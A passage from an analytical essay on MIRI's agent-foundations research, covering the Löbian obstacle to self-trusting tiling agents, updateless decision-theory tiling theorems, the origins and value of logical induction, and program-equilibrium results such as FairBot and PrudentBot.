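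The calculation assumes that nobody ever catches and fixes an error. Today's self-modifying systems change far less often than it assumes, and their developers can undo a bad update. A commenter on Payor's post also suggested another way to stop risk from accumulating, which was to prove that the risk at each generation is below some bound, with bounds that shrink fast enough for the total to stay small however long the chain grows. Payor thought this might be sensible in a realistic setting, but asked why anyone should trust the probability distribution used to calculate the risk. An agent's confidence in its own probabilities is another case of self-trust.

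The researchers' best reply is that Löb's theorem is one example of a diagonal argument, and diagonal arguments also arise outside logic. In a diagonal argument, someone builds a case that refers to a reasoner's own verdict and contradicts it. One example is the sentence "this agent gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the agent assigns it 0.3, the sentence is true and the probability should have been higher, but if the agent assigns it 0.8, the sentence is false. An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly therefore cannot assign the sentence any sensible value. The method from the first workshop avoids this problem by letting the agent know its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small error, though Demski and colleagues acknowledge that no computer could run the method in full.

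An environment can create the same problem without any logical sentences, by simulating the agent, predicting its action, and penalizing whatever it predicted. However the agent reasons, it then settles on the wrong action, and it would do better to rewrite itself into something the environment fails to predict. The theorem of Moser and colleagues about automated gates uses the same kind of construction, and it covers tests and reward models as well as proofs.

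Still, all of these cases are constructed to cause trouble. Program verification works despite undecidability because it is restricted to programs that can be analysed, and agents might manage self-trust in a similar way. Critics repeatedly asked for a plausible self-modification that would go wrong because of Löb's theorem, and nobody produced one. Fallenstein could describe toy agents that got stuck but not a realistic one, and explained that nobody could write down a realistic general AI at all. That is a fair explanation, but it still leaves no evidence that the obstacle matters in practice.

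The critics seem to have been right that, strictly speaking, the Löbian obstacle is a problem for agents that act only on proofs. Demski has since moved some way towards their position, and in the comments on *Seeking Collaborators* calls proving a safety condition for every action worse than proving safety properties of the whole system. But the critics did not show that an agent using probabilities has good reason to trust itself. For 12 years after Armstrong's post, the literature had very little on what such a reason would be.

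### The solution that did not appear

In November 2018 Nate Soares mentioned in passing that he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original tiling problem while working on something else. In a note, he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and added that he wasn't putting much time into writing papers. MIRI (2018) presented the paper as a major result in that year's fundraising post, calling the recent public work in agent foundations small compared with "Nate's forthcoming tiling agents paper" and a forthcoming paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on inner alignment.

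The paper by Hubinger and colleagues came out in 2019, but Soares's tiling paper does not appear to have been released. When Demski and colleagues described the state of the problem in 2025, they cited the 2013 draft for agents that reason by logic and mentioned no later solution. Two months later, Payor asked readers for references and also cited no solution by Soares.

Soares may well have had a correct proof, but an unpublished solution can't count as evidence that self-trust became clearer, because the deconfusion argument depends on one person's understanding reaching others. Anybody who solves the problem now will have to redo the work.

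A smaller result did become public. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a "limited tiling result" by Sam Eisenstat for agents based on logical inductors, which come to trust their own later probabilities. Under certain assumptions, such an agent eventually stops expecting to gain by letting another program choose its next few actions. The number of actions has to be fixed in advance. The other program also has to be simple enough for the agent to work out what it will do, so the result does not cover the Vingean case.

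The limit on the number of steps has a human parallel. A swimmer may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, but stay on the beach because she doesn't quite trust herself to keep going at every stroke. If the island recedes as her trust in herself grows, she may never set out. Eisenstat's agent likewise needs to trust every step of a plan, and the proof does not guarantee enough trust for plans that keep getting longer.

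### Agents that maximize expected utility

The 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues is the first public attempt at a full tiling theorem for agents that weigh probabilities in the ordinary way. These agents have a utility function, which scores each outcome, and they choose the action with the highest expected score. The question is whether such an agent would ever prefer rewriting itself to acting.

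Many agents that decide in the usual way, by updating on what they have seen, would have a reason to rewrite themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$10. On tails, it gives the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have handed over the \$10 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth \$45 on average, but once the coin lands heads, paying just loses \$10. An agent that updates will then refuse to pay, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that would pay.

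Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so in this case it pays. It should have no need to restrict its future choices. Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem that made this intuition precise, and they sketch three such theorems.

Demski and colleagues' first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, a version of the theory in which the agent uses a single calculation to choose a complete policy, a table that lists a response to every possible observation. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that outcomes depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without it and is worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes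 a few lines, but they find it unsatisfying because the agent chooses all its responses in one calculation and never has to trust a later self.

UDT 1.0 is closer to the real problem because the agent chooses each response separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. But it can fall into coordination traps. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before asking again. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that it probably chooses red the other time, it will choose red this time too, even though it would have done better to rewrite itself as a UDT 1.1 agent. The second theorem assumes that such traps don't arise. As Demski and colleagues say, the agent's self-trust then comes from a bold assumption that its decisions are good, not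 from how it makes them.

The third theorem is the serious one. Let *o* be the present observation, *a*ₘ an action that modifies the agent, and π\* the agent's own policy. The theorem states that no self-modification has higher expected utility than the best ordinary action:

$$E(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a_m) \;\le\; \max_{a \text{ ordinary}} E(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a)$$

The proof considers a self-modification that would force the agent to respond in a certain way to some other observation. Under a fairness assumption, the agent can treat this as equal in value to an outwardly identical action without the modification, given that its policy already contains the forced response. That action and the forced response together can't be worth more than the best pair available. The agent then expects its later choice, whatever it turns out to be, to be as good as the matching half of that best pair. Since it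 knows that it will choose by this rule, it gains nothing by forcing the choice now.

In this proof the agent knows how it will decide but not what it will decide, as the Vingean principle requires. No comparable theorem existed for probabilistic agents in 2013. The proof is weakest where the agent expects its unknown choice to be as good as the best one. Demski and colleagues call this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax and describe it as almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single entry in the policy and don't trigger further modifications, while a real self-improvement might change nearly every entry.

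The theorem as stated has two further limits. It shows only that the agent does not *strictly* prefer to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still do so. The expected utility is also the agent's own estimate, by its own utility function, so the theorem applies equally to an agent with a harmful goal and mistaken beliefs. Human trust in an AI system requires more than that, which may be why Demski could imagine researchers solving this whole area without learning much about such trust.

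### Doing without omniscience

The third theorem tacitly assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no computer does. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the 2025 paper, examines the case where the agent can make mistakes about its own future choices.

The first result is that if the agent's estimate of its unknown choice falls short of the best value by at most ε, then no self-modification looks more than ε better to it than the best ordinary action. The error does not grow in the rest of the proof, and errors in the other steps add to it.

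The paper then replaces the all-knowing agent with one that learns, following a theory of bounded rationality that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023. The agent keeps testing hypotheses about which actions lead to good outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, its average error over all rounds so far tends to zero, and so does the average appeal of self-modification. But an agent that misjudged itself on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would satisfy the theorem and never stop making mistakes. A low average error would not make up for a mistake that led it to delete a safeguard.

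The main version of the result also assumes that what the agent does in one situation carries no information about what it does in another. The paper gives two ways to drop this assumption. In the first, the agent considers only situations in which its actual choice beats the alternatives whatever it does elsewhere. This ensures tiling, but the agent may miss the best overall policy. In the second, the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It then learns what each combination is worth, provided the average payoffs don't drift.

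The second route gives a stronger theorem but shows less about self-trust. An agent that has tried everything knows that no modification could beat what it already does. It doesn't need to reason about how it makes decisions, and the proof omits that part of the 2025 argument. But the agent also has to try the disastrous combinations. Exploration doesn't require irreversible self-modification, because the agent can learn from outwardly identical actions, but some ordinary actions are irreversible too.

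All of these results cover an agent that changes one response and keeps its existing beliefs. If the successor runs its own learning process, there are two sets of probabilities to compare, and the paper lists this as an open question. Yet Yudkowsky and Herreshoff started with an agent that builds a separate successor.

### What is precise now and what is still confused

The theorems pass the first test, though less decisively than one might expect from so many results. Löb, Turing and Feferman had already worked out much of the logic, and most of the results before 2025 apply only to agents that act on proofs. The later results apply to a more plausible kind of agent, but only under assumptions that no real system meets.

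People can now state the following precisely:

- An agent that acts only on proofs can verify that its successor will do the same, but with the same proof system it cannot generally conclude that the successor's actions will succeed. The missing step is the soundness of that system.
- Such an agent can approve successors if it gives up one layer of trust per generation, discounts its goal with κ, or settles for a guarantee that proofs of safety will exist.
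- Trust between agents can be defined without mentioning proofs, as the absence of any preference for modifying the other agent.
- An updateless agent has no strict preference for certain very limited self-modifications if it expects its unknown future choices to be as good as the best ones it could name.
- If that expectation is slightly wrong, the agent's preference for modifying itself is at most correspondingly small.

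These questions remain confused or open:

- What entitles an agent to trust its own probabilities in the first place? Payor finds the guarantees for logical inductors incomplete, because they hold only in the limit and allow any finite amount of error on the way.
- Which earlier self should an updateless agent with limited computing power obey? Its first beliefs are almost arbitrary, because it has not had time to think, so it would be foolish to keep every commitment those beliefs recommend.
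- How can an agent approve a successor that has different beliefs, or that rewrites most of its policy at once?
- What would count as a genuine solution for agents that act on proofs, given that some constructions meet the formal requirements by a trick?
- Would any AI system that people are likely to build get into trouble because of these problems?

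## Whether logical induction came out of the work on self-reference

Logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, is the main later result that defenders credit to this line of research. One of its theorems concerns self-trust, but logical induction supports the case for the tiling work only to the extent that it came out of that work.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In logic, a true statement follows from any statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a perfectly consistent reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

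Real reasoners sometimes have to judge the result of a computation without running it. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives the example of a programmer choosing between quicksort and mergesort to sort a particular dataset. Running both would show which is faster, but would defeat the purpose of choosing. The programmer knows that quicksort is usually faster, but probability theory offers no account of how to use that knowledge.

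### Prices, traders and exploitation

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in an imaginary stock market. A share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. A slow process keeps adding to a list of proved statements. On day *n*, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner has to price statements sensibly long before their proofs appear on the list.

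A trader is a program that takes the day's number and the prices so far as input and buys or sells shares. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so there is always a price between one at which it buys and one at which it sells where it does neither.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent \$5 by then, and each share turns out to be worth \$1. If the price never moves, the trader gains another 50 cents every day forever, after risking only \$5. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose neither φ nor ψ has a proof, but "φ or ψ" does. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost \$5 in total but are worth at least \$10,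 because at least one of the statements must be true.

To define exploitation in general, let *T*ᵢ be the trade on day *i*. Let *W* be any way of labelling statements true or false that fits, by elementary logic, with everything on the list by day *n*. A trader exploits the market if the set of all possible valuations of its holdings,

$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ fits the list on day } n \,\Big\},$$

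has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a fixed sum and can make unlimited gains. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion.

The criterion relaxes a requirement from an old argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who breaks those laws will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is sure to lose. But a bookmaker can make a Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only reasoners who know every logical fact are safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only against bookmakers with limited computing time.

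*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, explains why prices that such traders cannot exploit should reflect good reasoning. If an efficient method could find a pattern in mathematics that the prices did not reflect, a trader could use it to make money without limit. The prices must therefore come to reflect any such pattern.

### A distant digit of pi

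Suppose we have a series of statements of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", where the position of the digit grows so fast from one statement to the next that no trader has time to calculate the digit. Suppose also that no efficient strategy can pick out a group of these digits in which sevens are unusually common or rare.

Suppose the market keeps pricing each new statement at 6 cents. A trader could buy a share whenever the price is below 8 cents, then wait until someone has calculated that digit before buying another. A thousand shares would cost \$60, and about a hundred of them would pay \$1 each, for a gain of about \$40. The trader could repeat this indefinitely while risking only one share at a time. Since no trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price can fall below 8 cents only finitely many times.

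The same argument applies to any threshold below 10 cents, and a trader that sells shares can profit from prices that stay too high. So the prices of new statements must approach 10 cents. Once someone calculates a digit, the price of the statement about it moves to zero or \$1, while the prices of statements about later digits stay near 10 cents.

In a series of provable statements, the prices of the statements must approach \$1, even if the proofs are far too long for anyone to have found yet. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could trust the next one before checking it.

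### How the algorithm sets the prices

It isn't obvious that a computer could produce such prices, since there are infinitely many traders and each reacts to the prices. The algorithm merges the traders into one and then sets prices that this combined trader cannot beat.

The logical induction algorithm first lists all efficient traders and uses the first *n* of them on day *n*. For each trader it creates copies with budgets of \$1, \$2, \$3 and so on, scaling down their trades so that no copy can lose more than its budget. It then adds up the copies' trades, weighting the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so that together the copies can lose at most \$2. If any trader could exploit the market, its gains would eventually outweigh the losses of all the others, and the combined trader would exploit the market too.

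On day n, the algorithm works out how the combined trader would respond to any possible prices. It then searches for prices at which that day's trades gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The gains over all days therefore add up to less than \$1, so the combined trader can't exploit the market, and neither can any of the traders it combines.

Suitable prices always exist because the traders' orders change continuously with prices. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a rule that raises the price of everything the combined trader buys and lowers the price of everything it sells must leave some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost \$1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The algorithm tries one list of prices after another until it finds a close enough approximation.

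### What an inductor can believe about itself

Continuity also protects the inductor from the paradoxes that arise when an agent knows its own probabilities exactly. One example is a series of sentences, one for each day, of the form "on day *n*, this sentence costs less than 80 cents". Traders would buy if the price were clearly lower and sell if it were clearly higher. The price therefore approaches 80 cents, eventually getting so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

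The inductor also gains confidence in its own axioms, within limits. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, an inductor based on Peano arithmetic assigns a probability approaching 1 to there being no contradiction in proofs of up to *f*(*n*) symbols. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, never approaches 1. The doubt that remains because of Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't affect any particular search for a contradiction.

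The self-trust theorem concerns the inductor's own later probabilities. In rough form, for a statement φ and a probability *p*, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

The inductor assigns φ a probability of at least about 95 percent, conditional on its later assigning φ a probability of more than 95 percent. Its current unconditional probability for φ may be low, and it doesn't have to predict what probability it will later assign.

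The exact version covers a series of statements φ₁, φ₂ and so on that a program can generate efficiently. Let *f*(*n*) be some later day, and let *I*ₙ be a dial that reads 0 if the price of φₙ on that day is at most *p*ₙ. It rises steadily to 1 as the price goes a small margin above *p*ₙ. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot I_n\big) \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n \cdot \mathbb{E}_n(I_n),$$

where **1**(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and the symbol ≳ₙ means that the left side may fall short by an amount that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The dial replaces a sharp cutoff because a sharp cutoff would make the theorem false. If φₙ is the sentence "my later self will give this a probability below one half", then learning that the later probability is one half or more shows that φₙ is false. An inductor should not trust its later self there, and it doesn't.

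This is the closest thing in the literature to a probabilistic version of □φ → φ, the step that the proof-based parent could not take. It also respects the Vingean principle, because the inductor relies on conclusions it cannot foresee. But the tiling agents needed more:

- The parent had to approve a successor's *actions*. The theorem covers only beliefs, and a logical inductor makes no decisions.
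- The successor could be a separate machine with its own design. The inductor trusts a later stage of the same calculation, which works from the same growing list of proofs.
- The parent needed its guarantee before it built anything. The inductor's guarantee holds only in the long run, and its early judgements about its later self can be arbitrarily bad.
- The parent had to cover every action the successor might take. The theorem gives no useful assurance about a later belief that the inductor now considers vanishingly unlikely, since both sides of the inequality then shrink to zero.

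Sam Eisenstat's limited tiling result covers only some of the distance from beliefs to actions.

### What the documents show about its origins

The workshop of November 2012 produced the earliest relevant result. Christiano and the three other participants wrote it up in 2013 as a way for a system of probabilities to describe itself. Their reflection principle is that for any statement φ and any numbers *a* and *b*,

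$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1.$$

If the system's probability for φ lies strictly between 0.6 and 0.7, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The converse can fail at the endpoints, and this imprecision is enough to avoid the paradoxes of self-reference. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable probabilities exist.

Logical inductors have a property of almost the same form. If the price of φₙ lies between *a* and *b* with a small margin to spare, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the statement that it does. Both the margin and the gap between that probability and 1 shrink to zero as n grows. The proof that logical inductors exist also uses a fixed-point theorem and tolerates slight imprecision about the prices. These similarities are the best evidence that an *idea* passed from the self-reference work to logical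 induction.

Nothing in the paper confirms it, however. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the 2013 result once, as one of several ways to formalize the requirement that a reasoner know what it knows. Their long survey of related work traces the central ideas to other sources and mentions no tiling paper. The two papers have no author in common, but they certainly share the problem of how to assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities without contradiction.

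By the end of 2014, MIRI's research agenda listed logical uncertainty and reasoning about successors as neighbouring topics. In 2016, Soares wrote to Open Philanthropy that reflection was a special case of reasoning with too little time to deduce everything, and that the work on reflection was mainly meant to improve understanding of such reasoning. He also presented logical induction as a recent success in avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference. This is direct testimony that MIRI saw the two topics as one problem, though Open Philanthropy was a possible funder and had reason to want evidence of progress. Soares's account also makes logical uncertainty the broader topic, with tiling as one reason to study it rather than the source of logical induction.

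Some people worked on both self-reference and logical induction. Soares had worked on proof-based tiling agents before he co-wrote *Logical Induction*, and Fallenstein, who invented the κ method, helped write one of the two papers that led directly to it. But Garrabrant did the most to develop those two papers, and a footnote in MIRI's April 2016 announcement traces both to his response to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

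Solomonoff's theory, from 1964, describes an ideal predictor that considers every program that might be generating its observations and gives simpler programs more weight. It works well for sequences of observations but badly for arithmetic. Suppose someone lists mathematical statements in order and feeds the predictor their truth values. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and Soares explains that the predictor gives a probability of zero to all of them being true together. It then cannot reason sensibly on the assumption that they are. A method that Demski published in 2012 had the same fault, which arises even in a reasoner that never thinks about itself.

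### The two papers of 2016

*Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, dealt with logical relations between statements. Earlier methods could guarantee consistent probabilities only after infinite time, so a reasoner could be certain of two contradictory claims until it checked them. An inductively coherent reasoner becomes consistent sooner. Given a long series of triples, each containing exactly one provably true statement, it comes to assign each triple probabilities that add up to about 1, even before it can tell which statement is true. Garrabrant found that a modified version of Demski's 2012 method satisfies this condition.

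The other paper dealt with frequencies, such as the proportion of sevens in pi. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied a forecaster that sees the results of small computations and has to predict those of larger ones, which may take arbitrarily long to arrive. These delays cause trouble for the usual method, which trusts whichever predictor has been right most often. Suppose one toss of a fair coin settles a whole run of outcomes. If it lands heads, a predictor that always says heads will be right throughout the run, and by the end the usual method will be almost certain that the next run will be heads too. Their method avoids this by scoring each predictor only on outcomes spaced far enough apart that each is known before the next is counted.

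Neither paper was impressive by itself. An outside reviewer thought the second added very little to existing knowledge, and Soares largely agreed. Another reviewer found gaps in the proof of its main theorem, and Taylor posted clarifications in response. The papers were interesting because of the conflict between them. One method respected logical relations and the other handled frequencies, but neither helped with the other problem. The April announcement ended with the question of whether one algorithm could do both.

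*Logical Induction* offered an answer to the same problem, and an early draft is dated 6 August 2016, fifteen weeks after the announcement. Soares says it came out of attempts to combine the advantages of the two papers, and the mathematics supports his account. Every logical inductor is inductively coherent, and *Logical Induction* proves a stronger version of the theorem on frequencies using the same device of well-separated outcomes. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor also co-wrote the final paper.

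The documents show that logical induction came out of research on logical uncertainty. They also show that it shared an employer, some researchers and a problem with the tiling work, but a shared idea is only probable.

### Whether it would have appeared anyway

Most of the ingredients of logical induction existed outside MIRI. Haim Gaifman defined consistent probabilities over logical statements in 1964. Ian Hacking called in 1967 for a weaker version of the Dutch book argument, suited to limited reasoners, and Ellery Eells repeated the call in 1990. Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used betting markets as a learning method in 2012. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed an attractive but uncomputable system, and Scott Aaronson argued that philosophers should take limits on computing time into account. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge all of this work.

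Research on prediction by betting had come even closer to the algorithm. In 2001 Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk based probability theory on a game in which a sceptic bets against a forecaster's prices. In 2005 Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer showed that the forecaster can always choose prices that keep a given continuous betting strategy from winning. The logical induction algorithm keeps its combined trader from winning in much the same way. Someone who knew this work and was interested in mathematical statements could have reached the criterion without thinking about self-modifying machines.

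The design of the theory supports the same conclusion. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner about mathematics. They designed the algorithm to satisfy just two, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it. Ten others followed from those two, including knowledge of its own beliefs and trust in its future beliefs. The algorithm could have been identical even if no one had asked for self-trust.

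But nobody outside MIRI combined the ingredients, though Hacking's proposal had been in print for 49 years and the forecasting result for 11. Philosophers who cared about mathematical uncertainty rarely wrote algorithms, and forecasting researchers rarely cared about unproved theorems. MIRI paid people to work between these fields for several years. The draft came fifteen weeks after the open question, which suggests that the hard part was arriving at the question. I. J. Good had described the underlying difficulty in 1950, so it seems plausible that anyone else would have taken a long time to solve it.

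The work on self-reference probably influenced which theorems were proved about logical induction, since a forecasting researcher who found the criterion would have had little reason to ask whether the inductor trusts its later self. It probably also helped show which properties to give up. In 2013, Demski and Will Sawin, who attended that December's workshop, proved that no computable method can approach beliefs that avoid unfounded certainty, meet a weak standard of consistency and also become sure of every general law whose instances all hold. Garrabrant and colleagues accordingly gave up the last of these. But Sawin and Demski's theorem is about logical uncertainty, and its only connection with tiling is through the workshops.

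Agent foundations as a programme therefore deserves substantial credit for logical induction, and the work on tiling deserves much less. If MIRI had funded only research on logical uncertainty, it would probably still have obtained the logical induction criterion, but it might have obtained the self-trust theorem later or not at all.

### How much logical induction is worth

Nate Soares's claim that nobody could previously write down a theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical facts was too strong, since Demski's 2012 method was computable and its probabilities became consistent in the limit. The advance was that a logical inductor's probabilities become reasonable before the proofs arrive. A single condition also implies many properties that people had previously listed one by one. In 2018 Soares more modestly called logical inductors "at least a clue" about why people use words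 like "probably" in mathematics. That seems fair, and logical induction is a real case of deconfusion.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the logical induction algorithm is useless as a practical method. It searches by brute force through possible lists of prices, and they did not try to make it efficient. They compare it with Solomonoff's predictor, which no computer can run, and by that standard, a computable algorithm is progress.

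A deeper limit is that no program can calculate how long an inductor will take to become reliable. Suppose a program could take any provable statement and any level below \$1, such as 99 cents, and give a day after which the statement's price would stay above that level. To find out whether a statement was provable, one could search for a proof while checking whether the price ever violated one of these predictions. If the statement had a proof, the search would find it. If it had none, the price would settle below \$1 and eventually violate a prediction. This procedure would decide provability for every statement, which no program can do.

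The criterion also places no constraint on any particular day. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. An adviser to Open Philanthropy had raised this kind of objection to *Inductive Coherence*, and it applies equally to the later theory. The adviser argued that safety researchers want to know whether a fixed system is behaving reasonably now. A system that misses some patterns may be safe if it represents its uncertainty accurately, while one with excellent long-run guarantees may give confident wrong answers today. Soares replied that simple models can fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an explanation, but making it means conceding that the guarantees don't apply to any machine at any stated time. James Payor made much the same complaint about self-trust nine years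 later.

The later work that builds on logical induction is small and mostly comes from people close to MIRI. By September 2016, Soares was reporting new ideas in decision theory, at a very early stage. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's 2023 theory of bounded rationality took a related approach to choices instead of beliefs. *Math for AI safety*, which is for a wider audience, introduces logical induction after FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. FairBot either finds a proof within its budget or doesn't, while logical induction can represent the degrees of confidence in between. Logical induction also contributed to a larger grant for MIRI in 2017.

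If nobody else would have found logical induction for decades, MIRI made it available much earlier, but its yearly benefit has so far been modest. Its clearest use has been in tiling research. Eisenstat's limited result is about agents built on logical inductors, Demski is currently studying when one inductor should trust another, and the 2026 work on agents without omniscience relies on the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues. The documents therefore contain clearer evidence that logical induction contributed to tiling research than that it came out of it.

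## Whether outsiders took up the concepts

Other results on self-reference spread further than logical induction, and groups in Zurich, Kaiserslautern and Beijing now cite some of them. A citation can reflect anything from courtesy to complete dependence, so it helps to distinguish three grades of uptake. A paper *mentions* a concept if deleting the reference would not change any of its conclusions. It *uses* a concept if part of its argument relies on the concept's definition or a theorem about it. It *depends* on a concept if nobody could have written the paper without it, usually because the paper's question came from the earlier research.

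Citation counts don't distinguish using a concept from mentioning it. A survey that lists the 2013 tiling paper in a long bibliography adds one to the count, and so does a paper that uses its central idea. Counts also include self-citations and miss readers who picked up an idea from forum posts, where much of this research appeared.

A paper can also depend entirely on one product of MIRI's workshops and not use another at all. So for each case we need to know how much workshop material the paper uses and whether that material came from the tiling work.

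### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets \$2 if both cooperate and \$1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets \$3 and the other player gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays \$1 more. Under standard game theory, both should therefore defect, and they end up with \$1 each instead of \$2.

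The game is different if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. In the 1980s Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. No defector can exploit it, and it earns \$2 against a copy. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium" for stable pairs of programs. But such a program defects against a rival that behaves identically if the rival's code is even slightly different. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because the opponent may be simulating you, and then neither simulation finishes.

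*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced simulation with proof. The paper's program FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as Peano arithmetic is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

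When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Suppose different programmers wrote the two. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Anyone who reads the code can prove

$$\Box B \rightarrow A \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Box A \rightarrow B.$$

A proof of "A and B" supplies a proof of A and a proof of B, and each of those makes one of the programs cooperate. So arithmetic proves

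$$\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B).$$

This is the condition in Löb's theorem, which says that arithmetic then proves A ∧ B outright. Both programs find the proof, and each player gets \$2. The programs never check whether they are alike, and they can even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided the systems share enough logic for the argument to work. They cooperate because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof and defects only when its search fails.

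Löb's theorem blocks the tiling agent but helps FairBot. The tiling parent needed □φ → φ for actions it hadn't examined, which Löb's theorem ruled out. FairBot's code makes □φ → φ true for one particular φ, and φ then follows by Löb's theorem.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, which is a weakness because defecting would earn \$3. Barasz and colleagues compare that opponent to a cold virus that could have mutated to make you sicker and didn't. Few people would feel obliged to infect their friends in return. Their second program, PrudentBot, therefore cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this proof in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the axiom because FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only if Peano arithmetic contains no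 false proof that the defector cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't rule out such a proof by itself. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and takes the \$3 from the unconditional cooperator.

Barasz and colleagues said their theorems showed that this kind of cooperation was possible but did not show that it was practical. No program does best against every opponent, because somebody can always write an opponent that punishes an arbitrary feature of the program's code. The assumption that programs can exchange source code with perfect reliability is also artificial.

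The cooperation work and the tiling work involved largely the same people and place. The cooperation work took shape at MIRI's April 2013 workshop, where, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also refined the tiling paper. Both are among the cooperation paper's six authors. But Barasz and colleagues credit the theorem about two FairBots to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, and their references don't include the tiling paper. LaVictoire, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the post that announced the preprint, traces the project to ideas about decision theory on the forum LessWrong. Slepnev's proof would probably exist even if nobody had asked about self-modifying machines.

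*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) presented the result at a workshop at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. MIRI describes it as essentially a shortened version of the earlier paper. Only two of the six authors gave MIRI as their affiliation, but the project came out of MIRI's workshop, so it isn't outside use.

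### Making the proofs short enough

FairBot as defined searches through infinitely many proofs, but a real program has to stop somewhere, say at proofs of *k* symbols. This limit seems to make the circularity a problem. The program cooperates only if a proof of at most *k* symbols shows that it will cooperate, and such a proof would seem to need to describe a search much longer than the proof itself.

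Barasz and colleagues noted that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Andrew Critch, whom they thank for comments, proved a more general one, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019. Write □ₖ for "has a proof of at most *k* symbols". In rough form, if a system proves

$$\Box_k\,\varphi(k) \rightarrow \varphi(k)$$

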